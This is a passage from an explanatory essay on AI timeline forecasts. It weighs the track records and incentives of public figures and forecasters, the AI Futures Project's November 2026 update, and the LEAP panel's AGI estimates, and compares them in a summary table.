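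By 4 September 2026 the Ledger had settled five of its 11 forecasts and judged that one had come true. In a bet with the researcher Paul Christiano, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky correctly predicted that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's system solved five of the six problems perfectly and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. The misses included Musk's guess, Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

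The Ledger's one success in five is hard to compare with the very different record Todd describes. Five is a tiny sample, and the site deliberately collects "the loudest public predictions about AI", which are more likely to be extreme. Todd mostly checked forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue, so his article is better evidence about the pace of measurable progress. The Ledger is more useful for judging how far to trust the dates famous people predict.

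### What each side gains

Marcus accuses Musk of making projections that raise his companies' share prices. Musk has an obvious incentive to do so, but that doesn't prove he disbelieves what he says. He can benefit from an optimistic forecast as soon as he makes it, and a missed deadline does him little harm if reporters don't bring it up. Marcus complains that they rarely do, and cites an article in The Information that repeated several of Musk's predictions without looking at his record.

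OpenAI and Anthropic also need investors to pay for computing power years in advance, so their leaders benefit from predicting that such models will arrive soon. They also know about unreleased models, which may be why they were less wrong than outsiders about measurable progress. Their commercial interest justifies asking for a test of their forecasts, but it is weak evidence that the opposite forecast is right.

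Altman's statements have also shifted. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. That September he said AI might make discoveries within a couple of years that would start to feel like superintelligence. In an interview a year later, he said he had not thought a year earlier that "we would be on a short-term trajectory to superintelligence". Unless he counts a couple of years as more than short-term, the later remark makes his earlier confidence look exaggerated.

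Sceptics have incentives as well. Marcus has a large newsletter and a reputation for predicting disappointment, and he would lose some readers and some of that reputation if he suddenly changed his mind. In late 2025 he reviewed his seven predictions about GPT-4 and found that nearly all still applied to newer models. In most of these predictions, he claimed that some kind of error would persist but not how often it would occur, so a model that made a hundredth as many mistakes would still fulfil them.

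One of his forecasts from that review was easier to check. He wrote that if scaling had largely stopped improving models, demand was sure to decline. Instead, OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue grew faster than superforecasters had expected. Either scaling was still improving models, or demand doesn't depend on scaling as he thought.

Independent forecasters have less money at stake, but they are not neutral. Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has a reason to find that others' forecasts were too slow, although he reports his own misses in detail. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, wants companies to pause or slow the development of frontier AI, and short timelines make doing so more urgent. Anonymous survey participants lose almost nothing if they answer carelessly.

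Incentives can't explain all overconfidence, because people with nothing to sell are overconfident too. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (2025), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes asking readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. They could have given very wide ranges to be safe, but many gave narrow ones that didn't overlap. On a question about programming contests, the ranges overlapped so little that at most half of the readers could be right, whatever the outcome.

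### What forecasters expect now

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will "likely arrive at some point in 2027", assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI "better than top human experts at virtually all tasks" will arrive before 2028.

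Their main evidence was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was now progressing. They calculated that AI alone was making progress there about 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Several simple extrapolations then gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 for the automated researcher, and a version of their full model gave February 2027.

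Many of these methods start from the same estimate, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind it, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

Their earlier forecasts moved in both directions. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their most likely year when they published *AI 2027*, but their median dates were somewhat later. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote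 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines "haven't changed much", but one report changed them less than three months later.

Other forecasters have also revised their dates in both directions. According to FutureSearch (2026), Amodei and the community on the forecasting site Metaculus moved their AGI dates later during 2025. Everyone in FutureSearch's comparison who changed their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Such large swings suggest that the next important result could move the dates by years again.

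*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Experts on the LEAP panel gave much later dates in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, defined AGI as a commercial system that can do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do them better than a professional at the 90th percentile and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

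The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of AGI of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the date with an even chance in the late 2050s. These overall figures are approximate because they combine medians from different questions.

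The institute has had trouble with such wording before. In late 2025 its report appeared to give a 23% probability to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out that participants had instead estimated the share of panelists who would later say that this scenario best matched reality. If every expert were sure that exactly 23% of the panel would choose it, the average answer would be 23% even though nobody expected a majority to choose it. The institute corrected the report.

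LEAP's experts gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, while Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of meeting a higher standard before 2028. Part of the gap exists because the panel answered before Astra, the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's report on Anthropic. Another part may come from the requirement that most panelists agree, which could take years after the technology exists. The rest is probably disagreement about how far progress in research and coding will spread to other work.

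| Forecast | Made in | Whom AI has to outperform | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project) | November 2026 | The best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI ahead on virtually all tasks (AI Futures Project) | November 2026 | Top experts | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Superhuman AI (Sentinel) | November 2026 | People in general | About 2028 |
| AGI (LEAP experts) | April–May 2026 | Professionals at the 90th percentile | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
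| AGI (LEAP superforecasters) | April–May 2026 | Professionals at the 90th percentile | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |

None of these forecasts is about the typical person. The closest is a Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI. AI Forecast Ledger tracks it with a target of 2028 and listed it as pending in September. The question requires a single system to pass a kind of Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam. Nearly all adults can handle the pronouns, but most would miss the mathematics target, so even this question doesn't use the median adult as its standard.

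Forecasts about experts still set a minimum for the chance that AI will surpass everyone else on the same tasks. Anyone who gives a 50% chance to AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 should give at least 50% to AI that beats typical adults at those tasks by then. This minimum is less useful for LEAP's definition, which covers only economically useful work and so leaves out many everyday abilities.
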